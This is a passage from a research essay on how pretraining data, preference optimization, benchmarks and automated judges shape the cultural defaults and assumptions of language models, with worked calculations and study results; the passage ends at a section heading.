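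Another intervention suggests that some hidden states belong to no single language. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. They replace its hidden states with an average of states recorded while it translated "mill" between other languages. If the model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted states must have carried the concept without fixing the output language.

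They ran such tests on 26 pretraining snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 256 pairs of nouns. In the main setting, they took no states from prompts involving English. For most language pairs, the model still produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as when it translated the word normally, even early in training. Languages with more training data fitted the shared states better. In related work, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness when asked in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small".

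The choice of method accounts for part of the disagreement. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens, which applies a model's final step early, showed much more English than a method that compares a state with clusters of states from text in each language. A state can lie closest to the French cluster and still yield an English word under the logit lens. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right, but they found that English was weaker in more multilingual models.

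The two interventions are compatible because models can share concepts across languages in a space that lies closer to English when most of their training text was English. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the evidence for language-neutral states mixed.

Neither result shows that a model has an English or American worldview. If "water" appears inside a model writing French, that shows which word is available, but not whether the model treats water as a resource, a substance or a relative. English speakers themselves disagree about such things. A state shared by ten languages could also contain one narrow idea of a tree, such as one without roots, and the model could express that idea in all ten.

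The tests also favour concepts that translate easily. Körner and colleagues used words with a counterpart in every language they studied, which excluded categories that exist in only one language. Even these words did not always match in meaning. French *femme* covers both "woman" and "wife", and the model lost a point for answering "woman" when the word list gave "wife". A test of ontology would need to examine such differences instead of counting them as errors.

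The design of the network itself may also favour certain assumptions. Haghighi and colleagues ask whether a network built around cyclical time would give answers that treat time as cyclical. They offer this as speculation and have no experiment to support it.

### How the Generative Agents system selects memories

Software built around a model is easier to inspect. Haghighi and colleagues chose *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which 25 simulated characters live in a small town, because its developers published both the design and the code. The characters run on GPT-3.5 and keep a "memory stream", a list of short sentences about what they have seen and done. The list soon grows too long for the context window, so the software scores every memory and gives the model the highest-ranking ones that fit:

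score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory. The prompt's examples are brushing teeth for a 1 and a breakup or college acceptance for a 10. The software rescales all three values to between 0 and 1 and sets every weight α to 1.

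The paper mentions eating breakfast in one's room as an event that would get a low rating. Suppose a character, Mina, eats breakfast in silence with her mother each year to honour her dead grandfather. The memory stream records only that Mina is eating breakfast with her mother, and the model rates this 2. She also goes through a breakup, which the model rates 9. If the stream contains memories rated 1 and 10, the ratings of 2 and 9 scale to 0.11 and 0.89.

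Two days after the breakfast and a week after the breakup, a neighbour asks Mina about her family. With invented relevance values of 0.60 and 0.50, and neither memory retrieved so far, the scores are:

- Breakfast: 0.79 + 0.11 + 0.60 = 1.50
- Breakup: 0.43 + 0.89 + 0.50 = 1.82

If the prompt has room for only one of them, the breakfast is left out. A rating of 9 would have raised its score to 2.28 and put it first.

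The disadvantage grows because retrieving a memory makes it recent again. After 30 days without retrieval, the breakfast memory's recency is about 0.03. Even if someone asks about that breakfast, so that the memory's relevance is 1, it scores only 1.14. A breakup memory that the software retrieved moments ago scores 1.89 with a relevance of 0. If enough memories like that fill the prompt, Mina will not recall the ritual even when asked about it.

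Importance also controls when a character "reflects", or draws general conclusions from recent memories. The model does this when the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which takes about 19 events rated 8 or about 75 rated 2. Haghighi and colleagues ask whether the model, the designer or the user should decide what is important. They also point out that dreams and visions, which matter in many traditions, never enter the stream.

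### Persona text and individual memory

Each character begins as a paragraph of description, and the software stores every phrase as a memory. John Lin's description includes "loves his family very much". Haghighi and colleagues argue that such brief descriptions encourage caricature, because the model has to fill in the rest of a person from an occupation, a few traits and a name. They also object that later events cannot rewrite the original text. For instance, a fire on Isabella's stove may change her life without changing her assigned identity.

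That objection is only partly right. The starting phrases stay in place, but the developers say later memories can outweigh them. After other characters kept suggesting literary events, Isabella said she was very interested in literature, which had not been among her original interests. The developers suspect this happened because post-training had made the underlying model too agreeable.

A more basic assumption is that memory belongs to an individual. Each character has a private store of memories and reflects by summarizing them. Haghighi and colleagues contrast this with memory held by a community, a family line or a place, and suggest that agents could summarize information together or through ceremonies. These alternatives show that private memory is a design choice, though whether they would make a better simulation is an open question.

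### The believability test

To evaluate the system, 100 people in the United States watched a replay of a character's life and ranked five sets of interview answers by how believable they were. The full system wrote one set, and three versions with parts of its memory disabled wrote three more. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth after watching the same replay and reading the character's memories. The full system scored 29.89 on a scale derived from the rankings, and the crowdworkers scored 22.95.

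The crowdworkers in this comparison were not trained actors, and they were playing simulated characters rather than themselves. The developers said they wanted a basic standard of competence, not the best that humans could do. Stanford HAI describes the crowdworkers as "actual human actors" and asks whether definitions of human behaviour have become too narrow for humans to meet, but the result does not support so broad a conclusion.

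Haghighi and colleagues make the better point that evaluators could look up everything in a character's memory, so they may have penalized forgetting and inconsistency, which are common in real people. A developer who used this test to improve the system could move it towards an idea of people as less forgetful and more consistent than they are.

### What sits in the network and what sits in software

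Most of the assumptions that Haghighi and colleagues identify in the system are in its code or prompts. The table separates these from assumptions in the model itself.

| Assumption | Where it sits | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakups matter and brushing teeth does not | Prompt | Rewrite a sentence |
| Importance counts as much as relevance | Code | Change one number |
| A person is a job, some traits and relationships | Persona text | Write a different description |
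| Each character has a private memory | Code | Add a shared memory |
| Characters are polite and agreeable | Network | Train the model further, or try to override it with a prompt |
| Breakfast is mundane unless the text says otherwise | Network and prompt | Explain its meaning, or let a person rate it |

A programmer could make the first three changes in an afternoon. A shared memory would take longer to design, but it wouldn't require retraining the model. The changes in the last two rows are harder because the model's defaults return wherever the prompt doesn't override them. In the simulation, some characters walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because by default the model treated dormitory bathrooms as shared by several people at once. The developers suggested describing it as a "one-person bathroom". That works once somebody has noticed the assumption, but a developer cannot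 write a correction for every assumption in advance.

The scoring formula is easy to edit, but it is still in use. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, keeps recency and a language model's importance ratings, but replaces the single relevance measure with matching by keyword, meaning, or place and time. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also has a language model estimate importance and uses a weighted score to retrieve memories. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a review of agent memory, most systems that retrieve memories in this way still use the original scheme because it works well enough.

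Many coding agents now keep notes in a text file instead, such as the CLAUDE.md file used with Anthropic's models. A user can open the file and write that a certain breakfast matters.

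## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and human preferences

Post-training made the characters in *Generative Agents* polite. The views a model expresses after post-training depend on who writes and judges the answers it learns from, and on the mathematical method used to combine their judgements.

### Who writes and judges the answers

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. Of the 19 who completed a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about 90% had a university degree. The largest groups came from outside the West, but these raters were far better educated than most people in their countries. The figures are old and cover one company's contractors.

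Raters don't necessarily choose what to reward. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Anthropic gave the mostly American crowdworkers behind its HH-RLHF dataset more freedom to decide what counted as helpful or harmless. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients with power over raters often select the values that raters apply. So a rater's nationality is a poor guide to whose values a dataset contains.

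Companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Anthropic built a training method around such principles, in which a model revises its own answers to fit them and then picks the better of two answers. The model's choices replace many human judgements.

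The principles still need interpretation, and whoever writes worked examples for them decides part of what they mean. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) argue in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* that a phrase such as "be helpful and harmless" does not settle concrete cases, and they note that Anthropic's method also needs worked examples.

### How one reward model can turn a majority into near-unanimity

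Raters often disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference optimization that uses a separate reward model. That model gives every answer a single score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the raters' choices:

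P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the gap between the scores that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. No information about the minority's share has been lost at this point, because the 60–40 split can be calculated from the gap.

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. They also penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that came out of SFT, because otherwise it might exploit errors in the reward model. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, training maximizes

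E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution to this problem is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the odds of A:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × 1.5^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability. With β = 1, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, and the model picks A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model picks A about 98% of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The table shows how often the model would pick A from even starting odds.

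| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

DPO has the same solution, so it amplifies majorities in the same way. The effect also applies to preferences that nobody holds strongly. When Slocum and colleagues twice asked a DPO-trained model for a short story about a doctor and a relative, it named the doctor Amelia both times.

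Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a model practically disregards the minority, "preference collapse". They trace it to the reference model, which rarely starts with even odds. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 10%, training ends at 14% with β = 1 and at about 86% with β = 0.1. If it gives A 1%, even β = 0.1 raises A only to 37%, and the minority's answer remains more likely. In their experiments with two small models, the reference model usually gave one of two answers nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so a long answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one.

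### What the calculation assumes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training assumes all raters form their preferences in the same way. The training therefore cannot distinguish two communities with firm and opposite views, split 60–40 in favour of answer A, from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling the comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how developers sample the comparisons and fit the model.

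Some disagreement among raters is noise. If 40% of raters chose B because they were tired or misread the question, raising A's share from 60% to 98% corrects their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and say that much of the 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF is probably random. Amplifying the majority's choice is harmful only where the minority's choices reflected real preferences, and the comparisons alone do not show whether they did.

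With three or more answers, the highest score may not go to the majority's favourite. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers like a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a rater places it above another. If 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, then A earns 120 points and B earns 140, so B gets the higher score although most raters prefer A. A low β would then amplify B's lead.

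Who is in the minority also changes from one question to the next. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) observes that a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If ten unrelated questions each split people 60–40, a model that always gives the majority answer would match all ten preferences of only about 0.6% of people (0.6^10).

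Finally, the formula describes the end point of perfect training. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to where it started.

### When a model's stances form

Preference optimization starts from a model that SFT has already changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through both stages to see when their stances shifted. The models were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset of prompts from people in 75 countries, to select 50 test questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

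At regular points during training, each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with 92% of these labels.

Each model underwent supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one of two popular datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and an OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca began with 175 examples written by people, from which an older OpenAI model generated about 52,000 more. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions and do not choose them for the opinions they contain.

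The two datasets nevertheless led to different stances. After training on WildChat, Llama 3's 3-billion-parameter model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the same base model was only 1 point more likely to be neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. These changes matched the training data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

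Alpaca's examples tended to support whatever the topic was, including the death penalty as well as gender equality, which suggests a habit of agreeing more than a consistent political outlook. A user who asks only about immigration could not tell the habit from the outlook. Bhatia and colleagues connect the tendency to agree with the agreeable tone of much synthetic data. The measure also captures values more than ontology. For example, a model can stay neutral on immigration while assuming that the world consists of nation states with borders.

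The researchers next applied three methods of preference optimization: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a common reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. They trained on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers from several models. The stances from SFT changed little overall, which the researchers attribute to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. If a rater picks the clearer of two neutral answers about abortion, for example, training on that choice does not push the model toward a different stance.

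Preference optimization still produced some sizeable shifts. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 18 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had in the smaller Llama 3 model. SFT generally had the larger effect, but the paper understates the effect of preference optimization when it describes "minimal to no value drift" at this stage.

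To see what clearer contrasts would do, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data they marked every supporting answer as preferred, and in another every opposing answer. The results for Llama 3's 3-billion-parameter model on immigration depended on the method:

- DPO raised support by 53 points when supporting answers were preferred. When opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model part of the way, but opposition did not become the main stance.
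- SimPO raised support by 15 points when supporting answers were preferred.
- PPO changed support by no more than 2 points with either version.

The paper concludes that preference optimization can override the stances a model learns in supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, preference optimization strengthened an existing stance much more easily than it reversed one.

The PPO result also shows that real training can amplify a majority far less than the formula predicts. Bhatia and colleagues report a β of 0.05 for PPO, which should turn even a 60% majority into more than 99.9%, and in this data one side won every comparison. Yet the model hardly changed, presumably because training stopped far short of the optimum or because the reward model had not learned to recognize the stance. The method has a built-in tendency to amplify majorities, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

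### Defaults and the ability to take another view

A default stance would matter less if users could easily override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether post-training also affects users' ability to do so. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for each side of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six dimensions.

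With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen the whole dataset once. They did so even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. As training continued, the models became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Weaker penalties made this worse in both DPO and RLHF, which is consistent with the amplification formula.

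When steering failed, the models usually could not identify which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, they identified the answer but refused to give it. Some models that failed on multiple-choice questions could still argue for the other side in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

Dierking and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability by training the models only to recognize which answer belonged to which side, which mostly left the default stance in place. A developer could therefore keep a default stance and still make it easy to override. The experiment deliberately used one-sided training data, whereas companies combine many objectives, so it shows what post-training can do but not how much ability commercial models have lost.

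### How well base and post-trained models match survey answers

If post-training narrows a model's answers, a base model should reproduce the range of opinion in a population better than the assistant built from it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this with the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Models received short descriptions of real respondents from 12 countries and predicted 10,000 of their answers to six questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B as it goes through Tulu 3, a post-training sequence. Spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 means the two are equally spread out. Distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the human distribution.

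| Stage | Exact matches | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's did, but its overall distribution was the closest to theirs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) halved the spread of the model's answers and raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model had a spread of 0.71, so the amount of variation lost depends partly on the post-training method.

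Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. Predicting the most common answer to each question for every respondent would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any model in the table, but would have left out everyone who disagrees. When Ziaei trained the DPO version further on survey answers, its accuracy rose to 57.9% while its spread fell to 0.50. The loss was uneven, with a spread of 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.70 to 0.87 for the countries that Ziaei classes as Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

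*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that base models came closer to human answers than their post-trained versions did. It used survey questions from many countries and compared the probabilities that models gave to each option with how people answered. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, three base models scored between 0.09 and 0.11, and their post-trained versions scored between 0.16 and 0.27. But the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so they would often have replied with something that was not an option. The measure doesn't reflect this because it rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1.

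The result can change when researchers ask a post-trained model to describe a population rather than play its members one at a time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. When it answered as 100 different people, about 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When it estimated the percentages instead, the figure was 22%. Repeating a question 50 times for the same simulated person produced the same answer every time in 57% of cases. GPT-4o also varied little when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, choosing 42 in 78% of attempts.

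Jang and colleagues also measured how well models could produce artificial distributions, such as a 70–30 split. In the OLMo 2 family, errors grew after each stage of post-training, first SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Further pretraining of a Qwen model, mostly on code, did not have this effect. The increase in errors is therefore connected with post-training rather than with additional training in general.

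A larger comparison even favours post-trained models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions, using a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option equal weight. The best post-trained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models consistently did better than their own base models.

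That advantage was largest where people mostly agreed and shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It became a disadvantage at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a question with two options. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training improved scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied.

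The comparison also mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of how the researchers obtained the models' answers. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, since each type does better that way. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that how well models matched individual people's answers varied strongly with the method used to generate responses. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, post-trained models did at least as well as their base models, although all did poorly.

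Post-training thus seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers more than it reduces the model's knowledge that people hold different views. Users can recover some of that knowledge by asking for a breakdown of opinion. But when people ask a chatbot for advice, each usually gets only one answer.

Models can also lose variety without all moving towards the same values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on situations where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Post-training made Llama considerably more likely to allow the personal preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

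## Benchmarks and automated judges

Developers test models throughout development and keep the changes that raise benchmark scores, as the Olmo team did with its small trial models. What counts as correct on the benchmarks then influences the next model, even if nobody trains it on the questions.

The developers of DCLM, a public web corpus, built their quality classifier this way. They tried several reference sets and settled on a mix of Reddit explanations and instruction-style answers after testing the candidates against benchmarks, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). The researchers behind that paper, from Apple, then turned this trial and error into a direct method:

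1. They represented about 14,000 benchmark examples and 10 million web documents as lists of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers.
2. For each benchmark example, they ranked the documents by similarity. A document's score depended on its best rank.
3. They trained a small classifier to recognize high-scoring documents, ran it on the whole crawl and kept the top 10% of the text.

Models trained on this text matched the accuracy of models trained on DCLM's own selection while using less than half the computing power. But choosing text to suit ten standard benchmarks weakened some of the models' broader abilities. When the researchers chose text to suit 39 other benchmarks, the models remained competitive on the original ten. Choosing text to suit a wider range of benchmarks can therefore limit the narrowing.

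### English captions and Western benchmarks

Choosing training data by benchmark results had a measurable downside for models that learn to match images with captions. In 2024, developers usually trained these models only on English captions, and the usual benchmarks supported that choice. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what this filtering removed. They made three versions of a web collection: one with only English captions, one with captions in all languages, and one with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, each with 10 billion image–caption pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

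| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects, mostly Western photos) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding an image's caption) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street (household items, 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GLDv2 (landmarks, 84 countries) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE (objects, six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

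A developer who tested models only on ImageNet and COCO, as many did, would have kept the filter that limited training data to English. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. On Dollar Street, it recognized 29.9% of items from households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of items from the richest group. Training on the translated collection narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

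Apart from landmarks, the gains were only one or two points, and without translation some were too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was larger when the researchers gave the models 25 example photos per country and had them guess where other GeoDE photos came from. The English-only models were right 23% of the time and the all-languages models 37%.

XM3600, a test with captions in 36 languages, did not reveal the problem. The three kinds of model did about equally well on its English and translated captions. Tourists probably took most of its photos from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 photos from the Arab world showed cars.

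The effect of the filter was partly reversible. Models that switched from English to translated global data for the last third of training reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost as high as models trained on global data throughout, but their ImageNet score fell to 68.4%. Models trained on global data first and on English for the last sixth balanced the two tests better. They scored 70.3% on ImageNet, matching the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, beating them.

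Later work found that the trade-off depends on scale. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared 10 billion with 100 billion different image–caption pairs, with the same amount of training. The larger collection reduced the error rate on ImageNet only from 25.6% to 24.9%, but reduced it from 59.1% to 53.7% for guessing where a Dollar Street photo came from. A team that judged the larger collection by ImageNet alone might have decided it wasn't worth gathering.

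*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the trade-off in a larger model by adding captions from the rest of the world without reducing the number of English ones, which took 2.3 times as much training data. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.3% on ImageNet and from 52.8% to 69.0% on landmarks. Adding the captions still lowered the ImageNet score in a smaller model, and in the larger model when the total amount of data stayed fixed. By the usual benchmarks, the English filter therefore made sense mainly for developers with small models or a fixed amount of data.

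### Translated exams

Developers of text models often test them in other languages with translated English exams. The usual choice is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English.

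Of the 2,850 questions, 28% met this definition. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African culture for 1.1%. Among questions with a regional label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. In one subject, moral scenarios, every question was culturally sensitive because the instructions specify "moral standards in the US", which a model must apply even when the questions are in Swahili.

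Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining ones. Rankings on the sensitive questions differed from those on the whole sample by an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, and rankings on the remaining questions by 3.4.

Culture does not explain all of that difference. The remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. There are fewer sensitive questions, so rankings based on them are noisier. The humanities also account for 56% of them, so a model can rise just by being good at history. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, probably because humanities questions were easier for them than science and medicine questions. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, they scored lower on the sensitive ones. The study is strong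 evidence that MMLU tests a lot of American knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much this distorts rankings.

A locally written test can still have little local content. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares translated MMLU with tests written in Nordic and Baltic countries. In SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events, 97.8% of questions are culturally sensitive. In Skolprov, taken from Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams, 14.3% are, about half the share in MMLU.

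Al Ghussin and colleagues catalogued 277 cultural tests, so such tests are no longer scarce. But a test influences a model only if developers use it to make decisions. For example, if they calculate a cultural score only after training, it has no effect on which text they kept in that model's training data.

### How judges pass on their preferences

Where no answer key exists, developers need another measure of success, as in the believability test for simulated people. Many now have a language model score the answers. This automated judge can directly influence a new model if its scores decide which answers that model learns from. Qwen 3 32B scored chat answers during Olmo 3's training and also rated the 89 million exchanges in *FineVision* for formatting and relevance. *FineVision*'s developers published the ratings so that others could use them to adjust the mix of data.

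Filtering can turn a judge's slight preference into a strong skew in the training data. Suppose that half of a model's answers are numbered lists, and that a judge prefers lists whenever two answers are otherwise equally good. If the model writes four equally good answers to each prompt and the developer keeps only the judge's favourite, about 94% of the new training answers will be lists (1 − 0.5⁴).

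Judges also tend to favour their own answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later research that links this tendency to how familiar the text is to the judge, so judges may also favour text by other models. The paper also notes that, in earlier work, strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. That figure is weak evidence of how well they judge answers that depend on local knowledge.

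*JuICE* (2026) compared automated judges with 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models had written. In one example, a story set in Indonesia mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Two language models also marked errors, and the researchers kept only those that the human reviewers agreed on.

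They then asked ten models to find these errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked matched an error on the list. No model found more than 48% of the errors people had originally spotted. The six best judges caught 36% to 72% of plain language mistakes, but only 19% to 31% of cases where an answer left out essential cultural context. If a developer trains a model on such a judge's scores, the training won't discourage the mistakes the judge misses.

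Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real errors that one reviewer disputed. The reviewers came mainly from universities, so they may have missed things that older or less educated people would notice. The researchers also warn against ranking countries by these scores, because the errors differed in kind and difficulty.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), automated judges scored AI-generated stories that members of five African communities had also rated. The match between the judges' scores and the members' ratings varied by community. For the amaXhosa, no judge's scores tracked the community's ratings reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Disagreement among amaXhosa raters is unlikely to be the main reason, since they agreed with one another moderately well. Xichangana raters agreed poorly with one another, so their average rating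 was a less reliable standard for evaluating any judge.

How closely automated judges agree with people also depends on the quality being judged. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On how well an answer did its task, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective scales, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

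*CURE* (2025) gives a more favourable result. Its judge's scores for 400 answers correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators. The judge and the annotators followed the same detailed rubric, whereas most judges in *JuICE* had to find errors with little guidance. A rubric may therefore make judges more reliable, but whoever writes it then decides what matters. However, giving one *JuICE* judge definitions and examples of cultural errors raised its overall score only from 0.43 to 0.44 out of 1.

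Automated judges also differ in the preferences they pass on. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement between judges about cultural sensitivity, with differences between languages. Raw agreement percentages can hide such disagreement. If two judges each call a random 95% of answers safe, they will agree on about 90% of all answers by chance. Before relying on a judge, developers can compare its verdicts with those of people who know the place concerned, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did in seven countries.

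### Tests with one right answer

Much testing concerns mathematics, code and facts, where developers can check answers without a judge. A proof's validity does not depend on who reads it, so selecting for valid proofs does not favor American opinions. Singh and colleagues found that only 23 of the 950 questions they reviewed in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were culturally sensitive, compared with 442 of 650 in the humanities.

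The choice of factual questions can reflect a worldview even when the answers are neutral. *MSQA* (2026) contains 1,064 questions based on sources from 11 language groups. Each question has one answer that anybody can verify, but people from different countries could accept every answer and still disagree about which facts a well-informed model should know. A developer who uses questions about American history to select training data will tend to keep text about American history, even if every answer is correct.

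Code can work as specified and still contain an assumption about people. For example, a programming test might require a registration form to reject anyone without a surname. Many Indonesians have only one name, but a program that accepts them would fail the test. The flaw is in the specification, so checking the code more carefully will not reveal it.

Even tests designed to measure diversity can take their categories from older benchmarks. Pouget and colleagues used only the 96 of Dollar Street's 289 household topics that they could map to ImageNet labels, which left out 44% of the photographs. They could measure how well a model recognized stoves in poor households, but not whether it recognized objects without an ImageNet label.

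Tests with one right answer also leave out most questions of ontology. Whether a model draws a tree with roots has no effect on its score in algebra or programming, so developers who follow those scores have no reason to notice or change what the model draws by default.

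## Whether finished models share one outlook

Developers filter similar web text, follow many of the same benchmarks and train on the outputs of one another's models, so their finished models could have similar outlooks. Researchers have looked for a shared outlook by comparing models' survey answers with those of people in different countries, measuring how similarly models answer open-ended requests, and reading answers closely for underlying assumptions.

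### Survey answers compared with national answers

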